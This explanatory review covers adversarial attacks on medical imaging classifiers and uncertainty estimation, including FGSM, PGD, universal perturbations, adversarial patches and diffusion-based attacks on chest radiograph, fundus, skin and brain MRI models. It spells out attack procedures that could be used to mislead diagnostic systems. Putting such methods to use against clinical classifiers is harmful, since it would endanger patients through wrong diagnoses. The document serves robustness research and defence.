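# Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation in medical imaging classifiers

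## What are adversarial perturbations, and how does a classifier report uncertainty?

A medical imaging classifier takes an image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of the retina, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic operations using millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately altered the image to cause an error. Uncertainty estimation means estimating how far to trust each answer, so that staff can review the doubtful cases.

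Research on adversarial perturbations and research on uncertainty began separately. Researchers were already fooling linear spam filters with deliberate edits in 2004, according to the taxonomy of machine-learning attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025), and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Bayesian neural networks, an early way of getting a network to report uncertainty, date from the early 1990s. Researchers later connected the two subjects in the hope that a network that can report uncertainty might do so when someone has tampered with the image.

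### From pixels to probabilities

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as a list of 50,176 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In an 8-bit file each number can take only 256 values, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, about 0.4% of the range. The network turns the list into one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

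pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. With two classes this reduces to the logistic function of a single score s, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 1 gives 0.73 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. Chest radiograph classifiers often apply the logistic function separately to each finding, since one patient can have both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

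Training a classifier requires a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The training procedure repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how much the loss would change for a small change to each weight) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

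### The attack

An adversarial perturbation of an image x with true label y is the change η that solves this problem, in the formulation of Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*:

maximise L(f(x + η), y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel. With ε = 1/255, every pixel may change by at most one grey level. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the others hardly change. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels. Each norm is only a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change. The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale, so ε = 8 on pixels that run from 0 to 255 is the same as ε = 0.031 on pixels that run from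 0 to 1.

Finding the exact maximum is usually out of reach for a deep network, so practical attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the full budget, whichever raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong classifications. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a budget of only 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph.

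Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
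4. Project: pull back to the limit any pixel that now differs from its original value by more than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, commonly 10, 20 or 40 times. Then, if computing time allows, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture applies only when the gradient is informative. Some defences make it zero or uninformative, and PGD then fails even though damaging perturbations exist. Feng and colleagues list this problem among the common errors in robustness testing.

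Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbations in that budget, because a stronger attack could cause more errors.

### Why tiny changes add up

Consider the simplest possible classifier for pneumonia, a linear one. Its score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels plus a constant, and the weights, some positive and some negative, average 0.01 in size. A certain radiograph gets a score of 1.0, hence a probability of 0.73. The attacker darkens by one grey level every pixel with a positive weight and brightens by one grey level every pixel with a negative weight (ignoring the few that are already pure black or white). Each change lowers the score by about 0.00004. Together they lower it by

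50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.968

and the score falls to −0.968, a probability of 0.28. The diagnosis has flipped, and no pixel has moved by more than the smallest step that the file format can store.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the score generally shifts by ε times the average weight size times the number of pixels, so the shift grows with the size of the image even though the largest change to any pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same amplitude shifts the score much less. If each pixel went up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, the contributions would mostly cancel. With weights all exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.009, some 224 times smaller than the adversarial shift. A classifier can therefore be steady under ordinary scanner noise and still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same amplitude. FGSM finds the exact worst case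 for linear classifiers of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. This has not held up well as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image. The arithmetic does show how much an attacker gains from being able to change tens of thousands of pixels, and the attacks work whichever explanation is right.

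### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes the attacker can compute gradients, which requires a copy of the model. NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and training data, as well as any defence it uses. Few real attackers know this much, but the setting shows the worst case, which safety tests are meant to measure. It also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to target both the defence and the classifier.

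In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial information, such as the model's architecture but not its weights, or data from the same source as the training set.

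A transfer attack needs little or no access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting images to the real system. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to err on the same perturbed images, but it is weaker than a white-box attack on the target itself. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. A robust accuracy figure reported without its threat setting can therefore make a system look much more robust than it is.

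### Why a softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence

People often mistake a softmax output for a measure of the model's confidence, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Far from the training data, a network's scores are extrapolations and can be large. Softmax can turn a large score into a probability near 1 even when no training example supports it. The probabilities must also sum to 1 across the listed classes, so a softmax classifier for lung disease will assign a full set of lung disease probabilities even to a photograph of a cat.

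Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of a handwritten 1 step by step. A standard network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, assigning high probability to the wrong digit.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If one bin has 600 films with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and another has 400 films with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy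 of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of that time were badly overconfident, although smaller networks a decade earlier had not been. This is partly because of the loss function. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can only reduce cross-entropy further by pushing the probabilities of the correct classes closer to 1. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, which softens the probabilities without changing the predicted class.

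Calibration has since improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models and found several newer families both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration error still generally grew as synthetic corruptions such as blur and pixelation became more severe, though more slowly in the newer designs. Poor calibration also appears in medical models. On the CheXpert chest radiographs, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (Güneş, 2026) measured an ECE above 0.14 for conventional networks and 0.089 for a new uncertainty-aware design. These figures are imprecise because the evaluation set held only 202 images.

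Good calibration does not guarantee that a classifier is useful for diagnosis or that its confidence is reliable under attack. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that assigns every patient a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but has no diagnostic value. Calibration is also an average over a population of ordinary images. An attacked image does not come from that population, so being right 95% of the time at confidence 0.95 on ordinary images does not guarantee the same accuracy on attacked ones.

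### Models that report their own uncertainty

An ordinary network has one setting of its weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over settings, the posterior, which gives more weight to those that fit the training data D and prior assumptions well. To predict, it averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Many different settings can fit the same training images. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but can diverge where data are sparse, so disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so every practical BNN approximates the posterior.

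Monte Carlo dropout requires the least computation of any such approximation. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at test time, ran the same image through the network T times with different units off, and averaged the results. They showed that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, and it works on any network already trained with dropout. According to Güneş, 30 passes take about 30 times as much computation as one, but Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so prediction need not take longer. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 healthcare studies, 24 of them on imaging, and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method.

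A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several complete networks, each trained on the same data from a different random start and in a different order. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, with five networks by default, and it matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout in the paper's tests. The method also included an optional step of training on FGSM images, with a perturbation budget of 1% of the pixel range, to smooth the predicted probabilities. Because this step is optional, a model described as a deep ensemble may or may not have had adversarial training.

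Evidential networks avoid averaging by using a single pass through one network, which produces a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes a typical version that passes each logit through a smooth, always positive function to get the evidence. Adding 1 to each eₖ gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of those parameters, the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. In a two-class problem, no evidence for either class gives a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. Evidence of 49 for each class also gives a probability of 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.02. A softmax output would be 0.5 in both cases, with nothing to distinguish them. Sensoy and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes misleading evidence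 towards zero, and they reported that their network withstood adversarial perturbation better than the BNNs they compared it with. But the evidence is still a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A film can be hard to classify because the image itself is ambiguous, a faint shadow that could be either of two things. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Or it can be hard because the model has had few examples like it, which is epistemic uncertainty, and more data should help. Averaging methods allow a simple attempt at separating them, through entropy:

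H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it divides exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information

The average of the entropies measures how undecided the individual networks are, and serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information measures how much they disagree, and serves as the epistemic part. Take an ensemble of two networks and a single finding, with all uncertainties in bits:

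| Probabilities from the two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The averaged probability is 0.5 in both of the top rows, but in one case the networks disagree and in the other they both give a probability of about 0.5. The bottom row is the most worrying because, if the finding is absent, both networks are wrong while every measure of uncertainty is low. An attacker who can shift all the networks' outputs in the same direction can produce this result.

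Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of this split but reject the interpretation of its two parts as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A model that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely scores only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, about half the figure for the two disagreeing networks above, although one would expect complete ignorance to score highest. They also note that the aleatoric figure is calculated from the model's own, possibly mistaken, beliefs, so it cannot be free of epistemic error. With the usual five to ten networks, the estimate of disagreement is also rough.

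Researchers still disagreed about the distinction in 2026. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes one camp that doubts the distinction means much and another that attributes the problems only to the particular formulas. The paper proposes deriving the measures from the choice of model and loss. The resulting entropy and disagreement terms depend only on the model's predictions, while a separate "grounding" term compares the model with reality and generally requires knowing the truth, which is unavailable at prediction time. This limitation seems more important for adversarial robustness, since no uncertainty score in the table compares the prediction with the patient's actual condition.

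### Referring the doubtful cases

A hospital can use these uncertainty scores for selective prediction. It sets a threshold τ, the model decides the cases whose uncertainty is at or below τ, and a person reads the rest. In a study that Loftus and colleagues reviewed, a classifier for diabetic eye disease exceeded 85% sensitivity when the 20% most uncertain decisions went to further inspection. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one, is another way to act on uncertainty.

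An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well ranking cases by uncertainty picks out a model's errors. It plots accuracy on the cases the model keeps against the share it refers, starting with the most uncertain. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 films correctly and refers 20. If those 20 contain eight of the ten errors, accuracy on the other 80 rises to 97.5%. If the uncertainty scores are no better than chance, the 20 will contain about two errors and accuracy will stay at 90%. If an attacker has made the ten wrong answers look certain, the model will refer only films it classified correctly, and accuracy will fall to 87.5%. The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, the average accuracy over all referral rates.

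*Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) compares two ways of finding unreliable predictions: estimating how uncertain the model is, and calculating how far the learned probabilities could shift before the prediction changed. On tabular data with no attacker involved, the two measures could differ, and neither was consistently better. Ranking predictions by a combination of the two usually matched or beat both.

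When there is an attacker, robustness and uncertainty need separate tests. Robust accuracy measures how often the diagnosis stays correct under attack. A second test should measure how often the uncertainty rises above τ when the diagnosis is wrong, so that the film is referred to a person. A network whose answers flip easily but always with high uncertainty would seldom issue a wrong diagnosis on its own, though an attacker could use it to flood the radiologists with referrals. A network that resists most perturbations but is confidently wrong on the rest may do more harm, even though its robust accuracy is higher.

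Raising the loss is enough to defeat the classifier, but to defeat the referral system too, an attacker must find a perturbation that changes the class and keeps the uncertainty below τ, within the same budget. Fewer perturbations meet both conditions, and it is reasonable to hope that often none would. However, Feng and colleagues draw a theoretical reason for caution from earlier work by Florian Tramèr. Anyone with a reliable detector of adversarial images could in principle turn it into a robust classifier, with a great deal of computation. Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so a claim to have such a detector needs as much scrutiny as a claim to have a robust classifier.

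## How easily do small perturbations change the output of radiograph and other clinical classifiers?

Small perturbations change the output very easily if the attacker has a copy of the classifier and its developers took no precautions. In the standard experiments, changing each pixel by at most about one grey level makes a network that classified about nine in ten images correctly misclassify nearly all of them. By 2019 researchers had shown this for retinal photographs, chest radiographs and skin images. It is less clear how much the result depends on the network, the data and the way errors are counted. Since 2025 some researchers have also moved from small pixel changes to images redrawn by generative models, for which it is not always clear what should count as an error. All these experiments used ordinary classifiers, whose only indication of uncertainty is the probability they output.

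### The first clinical tests

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One detected diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) in fundus photographs (images of the back of the eye), another detected pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) in chest radiographs, and the third detected melanoma in magnified skin photographs. Each started as ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) already trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. The researchers then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on public medical images. Nearly all the most successful medical classifiers of the time were built this way, so an attacker could easily build a similar network to practise on.

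The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1. The paper does not give the scale. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Fundus | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
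| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The white-box attack caused every image to be misclassified, with an average confidence of 100.0%. Average confidence on unaltered images was between 90% and 96%. A rule that sent low-confidence images to a doctor would have sent almost none of the attacked images. The transferred perturbations came from a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues called this a black-box attack, but it is closer to a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the architecture.

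The patches are a different threat because they are visible and no perturbation budget limits them. The researchers optimised each patch over many images, positions and rotations so that it would work on any image. Patches cut from real images, chosen because the network was most confident about them, did much less damage, so the adversarial patches did not work merely by covering part of the image.

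The chest result for the real-image patch also shows a weakness in how these studies measure success. Accuracy was 92.1%, but the AUROC was only 0.54. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier ranks every healthy image above every diseased one. High accuracy with a chance-level AUROC arises when one class far outnumbers the other, because a classifier can then be accurate by nearly always predicting the more common class. Accuracy on such data is a poor measure of whether the network can recognise the disease.

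### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the same three tasks and the same network to look for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifiers fail. With perturbations limited to 1/255, white-box PGD cut accuracy to 0% on fundus photographs and chest radiographs and to 0.4% on skin images. Single-step FGSM reduced it to 1.2%, 1.9% and 30.0%, respectively. On chest radiographs, PGD limited to 0.3/255 still cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.6%. Accuracy fell to 0.3% with three possible findings instead of two, and to 0.1% with four.

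These figures need two qualifications. First, a change of 0.3 grey levels disappears when the image is saved as an 8-bit file, because every pixel rounds back to its old value. Original radiographs often have more than 8 bits per pixel, so the change could survive in those. Second, the two-class chest classifier had an AUROC of only 0.61 before any attack, so it was poor at detecting pneumothorax even before its accuracy fell from 94%.

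Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, which they said often need a perturbation above 8/255. But the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which are harder because they must produce one particular wrong answer out of many, while their own attacks could succeed with any wrong answer. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph by altering each pixel by less than two grey levels. Medical classifiers may well be more fragile, but probably by less than Ma and colleagues' comparison suggests.

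Their main explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 has the capacity to sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, and telling a normal lung from a collapsed one should need much less. They found that the patterns an intermediate layer had picked out of medical images were simpler than those from photographs. To measure how quickly the loss rises around an image, they shifted its pixels by up to 8/255 along each of two directions, one taken from the network's own gradient and the other from separately trained substitute networks, and plotted the loss at every combination. The loss rose very sharply around the medical images but stayed nearly flat around the photographs. They also suggested that biological textures spread the network's sensitivity over areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but conceded that this is only part of the answer, since some photographs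 have complex textures too.

Saying that the loss surface is sharp nearly restates the problem, because a steep rise in loss means that small changes cause errors. The claim about size is more interesting. To test it, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a plain five-layer convolutional network with four ResNets of increasing depth. They used chest radiographs, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. All five networks were between 95% and 98% accurate on unaltered images. Their accuracies under white-box PGD, in per cent, were as follows:

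| Images | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| OCT | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals without the expertise to defend a network choose the smallest one that performs adequately. The table supports this only in part. Each row uses the budget that gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks, so it shows the small network's advantage at its largest. The three deepest ResNets do not rank consistently. Most of the gap is between the five-layer network and all the others, and that network differs from the ResNets in design as well as depth. Both attacks, FGSM and PGD, also rely on gradients, and it is unusual enough for an undefended network to keep 88% under PGD that the result should be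 checked with an attack that does not use gradients. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that bigger networks are safer.

The type of network may also matter. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh et al., 2022) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The two performed equally well on unaltered pathology slides, but the transformers were far more robust to white-box and black-box attacks.

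Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors that examined the network's internal activity could tell attacked medical images from clean ones almost perfectly, even though the perturbations were invisible to people. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised images from the three other attacks. The attacks were easy to detect because they shifted the network's attention from the lesion to parts of the image with no bearing on the diagnosis. But none of them was designed to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could produce less conspicuous features by targeting the diseased regions instead. Until someone has tried such an adaptive attack, the detection figures are best read as an upper limit.

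### One perturbation for every patient

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. An attacker can therefore prepare it once, without seeing the patient's scan in advance. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, made such patterns for seven network architectures. Their procedure starts with a blank pattern, picks a training image at random, uses FGSM to find a small change that pushes the image towards an error, and adds that change to the pattern. It repeats these steps for up to 15 passes through the training set, keeping the pattern's total size within the budget.

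They set the perturbation budget as a percentage of the average norm of an image. For chest radiographs under the ℓ∞ norm, 4% is about ten grey levels, roughly ten times what Ma and colleagues needed when tailoring the perturbation to each image. For Inception V3, a network popular in medical studies, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) was 90% on skin images sorted into seven classes, 74% on OCT scans sorted into four (with a 6% budget), and 80% on chest radiographs sorted into pneumonia and normal. Random patterns of the same size changed 12%, 3% and 3% of the labels, respectively.

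Fooling rates can mislead when there are only two classes, because a useless classifier can have a rate of only about 50%. Two of the other networks, VGG16 and VGG19, had about that rate on chest radiographs because they had begun to give nearly every film the same label. Half the test films showed pneumonia and half did not, so about half the labels changed. Inception V3, at 80%, was even worse because it was reversing most of its labels.

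Hirano and colleagues also made universal patterns that pushed the classifier toward a chosen label. With the perturbation limited to 2%, this time in the ℓ2 norm, one pattern made Inception V3 label 96% of chest radiographs as normal, and another made it label 93% as pneumonia. Patterns made on Inception V3 fooled other architectures about 45% of the time on skin images, but only about 10% on chest radiographs and 2% on OCT scans, hardly more than random noise. A universal pattern is easy to apply once it has been made, but making one for radiographs seems to require access to the target network or a very similar one.

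Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, built universal patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs, using the medical network's weights but none of its training data. They reasoned that fine-tuning changes a network little, so it should still respond to photographs and scans in similar ways. The patterns were weaker than those made from medical images but far stronger than random ones, with fooling rates of about 80% on skin images and 50% on chest radiographs. They caused most chest radiographs to be classified as normal. Networks trained from scratch on medical images were less vulnerable but not immune. Keeping patient data private is therefore not enough to prevent an attack if the weights are public.

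### Why the chest radiograph results are hard to compare

In most of these experiments, the network chooses among two to seven answers, exactly one of which is correct. Real chest radiographs often show several findings at once, and radiologists disagree about them. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, argued that this mismatch makes much of the earlier evidence unreliable. They reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest radiograph classifiers, published from 2018 to 2021. Nine reduced the task to two classes, nine tested a single architecture, and each relied on a single dataset. Only five tried anything more realistic than a white-box attack, and only two tested a strong defence. Fourteen used attacks that could have been strong, but ran them with few steps and small perturbation budgets.

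Their own experiments used three public collections: ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert, and PadChest. Six of their seven models were DenseNet-121 networks trained on different data, and the seventh was a ResNet. Each model gave a probability for each of 18 findings, and the researchers attacked 5,120 films from each collection.

They proposed k-accuracy to score the answers. It is the number of findings that appear in both the labels' top k and the model's top k, divided by k. For example, if a film shows effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and an enlarged heart, and after an attack the model's three highest probabilities are for effusion, atelectasis and a nodule, two of the three match and the 3-accuracy is 2/3. This score reflects that the attack replaced one true finding with a false one, whereas ordinary accuracy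 would only count the whole answer as right or wrong.

If the labels record only "present" or "absent", the measure is well defined only when a film has exactly k findings. For a film with one finding, a list of three must include two absent ones, and the definition gives no rule for choosing them. Chance level also rises with k. A model that picked findings at random would score 5.6% on average for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, so a higher score for k = 3 does not by itself show that the model still identifies the correct findings.

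The next table gives k-accuracy in per cent for the six DenseNet models under white-box PGD, with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps.

| Model's training data | NIH films, k = 1 | NIH films, k = 3 | CheXpert films, k = 3 | PadChest films, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 21.4 | 43.0 | 13.9 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 34.9 | 22.7 | 53.6 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 27.9 | 40.8 | 49.3 |
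| RSNA | 8.1 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.8 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 37.7 |

The models' robustness ranking depends on the test films and on how many of the top findings are counted. On NIH films, the model trained on NIH data is the most robust if only the top finding counts, but the PadChest model is more robust if the top three count. The NIH model ranks first on CheXpert films and last on PadChest films. The ranking of architectures also varies. When only the top finding counts (k = 1), a DenseNet trained on the combined data is more robust than a ResNet trained on the same data on NIH and CheXpert films, but less robust on PadChest films.

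Ghamizi and colleagues read these results as evidence that the 100% success rates in earlier papers were "far from true" and that some models resist attack. The first claim is correct for this measure, but the second seems too generous. On NIH films, no model kept more than 14% accuracy for k = 1 with a perturbation budget of one grey level, and several of the 3-accuracy figures are not far above chance.

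More seriously, the paper gives no k-accuracy for unattacked films, so readers cannot tell how much the attack lowered each score. On NIH films, the CheXpert model scored 1.6% against perturbations made on itself and between 1.3% and 1.4% against perturbations made on the other five models. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than white-box ones, so either these transferred almost perfectly or the model's score was already very low before the attack. In another test, the 1-accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the perturbation budget grew. True robustness cannot improve in this way, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The researchers suspected that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

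In their last experiment, they reasoned that confusing two findings that often occur together may do little harm, while a jump to an unrelated disease could do a great deal. They used the NIH labels to identify findings that rarely occur together, then used PGD to push the model's prediction for each radiograph towards findings that seldom accompany its top-ranked one. This directed attack was also more effective, cutting the NIH model's 1-accuracy from 13.8% to 2.7% and the combined model's 3-accuracy from 32.1% to 11.1%.

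Which model looked most robust again depended on the measure. The RSNA model had the smallest average squared error of the six under this attack, but its k-accuracy was zero for both k = 1 and k = 3, meaning it never ranked a correct finding among its top three. The paper's most useful lesson, which holds despite the missing baseline, is that a claim that one chest radiograph model is more robust than another means little without details of the test films, the measure and the attack.

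### Transfer between brain tumour classifiers

Recent work suggests that how well an attack transfers between networks depends a good deal on how similar they are. Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, trained seven networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on magnetic resonance images, then attacked each network with perturbations made on the others. The networks came from three families: BrainNet, based on ResNet; Dilation, a version whose filters cover a wider area; and BrainNeXt, which sends the image through many parallel paths. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, or about 5 to 13 grey levels.

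BrainNet and the Dilation networks, which share most of their design, were vulnerable to each other's perturbations. In the worst cases, BrainNet fell to 58% accuracy and a Dilation network to 60%. Perturbations from BrainNeXt reduced their accuracy only slightly, and both stayed above 88% when the attack was PGD. BrainNeXt also resisted perturbations from the other families well. Its largest version kept more than 87% accuracy on reduced-size images under transferred FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.03.

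These networks were much more robust than the chest and fundus classifiers in the 2018 and 2019 studies, even though the perturbation budgets were at least as large as in the 2018 study and several times larger than in the 2019 one. This is partly because most of the attacks were transferred from other models, but even white-box FGSM at 0.03 lowered the accuracy of the largest BrainNeXt on full-size images by only about 22 percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that medical images are exceptionally fragile.

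Unexpectedly, BrainNet and the Dilation networks lost more accuracy to perturbations when images were reduced from 512 to 160 pixels a side, and they lost the most when training also left out the usual random flips and rotations. In a linear classifier, a perturbation should shift the score less when the image has fewer pixels. Some other effect must have outweighed this one, perhaps the loss of fine detail that could have supported a more stable decision. Accuracy on clean images stayed high throughout, so it did not reveal the difference.

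### Attacks that redraw the image

A budget of a few grey levels covers only a small part of the ways a radiograph can change. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images guided by a text prompt. They added some noise to a real radiograph and had the model reconstruct it from a short prompt containing one adjustable, meaningless word. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss to change how the prompt is encoded until the classifier misreads the reconstructed radiograph. It does not adjust individual pixels, and no ε limits the result, but a penalty for differing from the original keeps the radiograph recognisable.

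Pal and colleagues tested an attack that lowered the AUROC of a DenseNet for detecting atelectasis from 0.79 to 0.39. It lowered the AUROC of the same design with 15 possible labels from 0.83 to 0.49. In both settings, they reported that the attack reduced performance more than FGSM, PGD and a third pixel-based attack, with less visible distortion.

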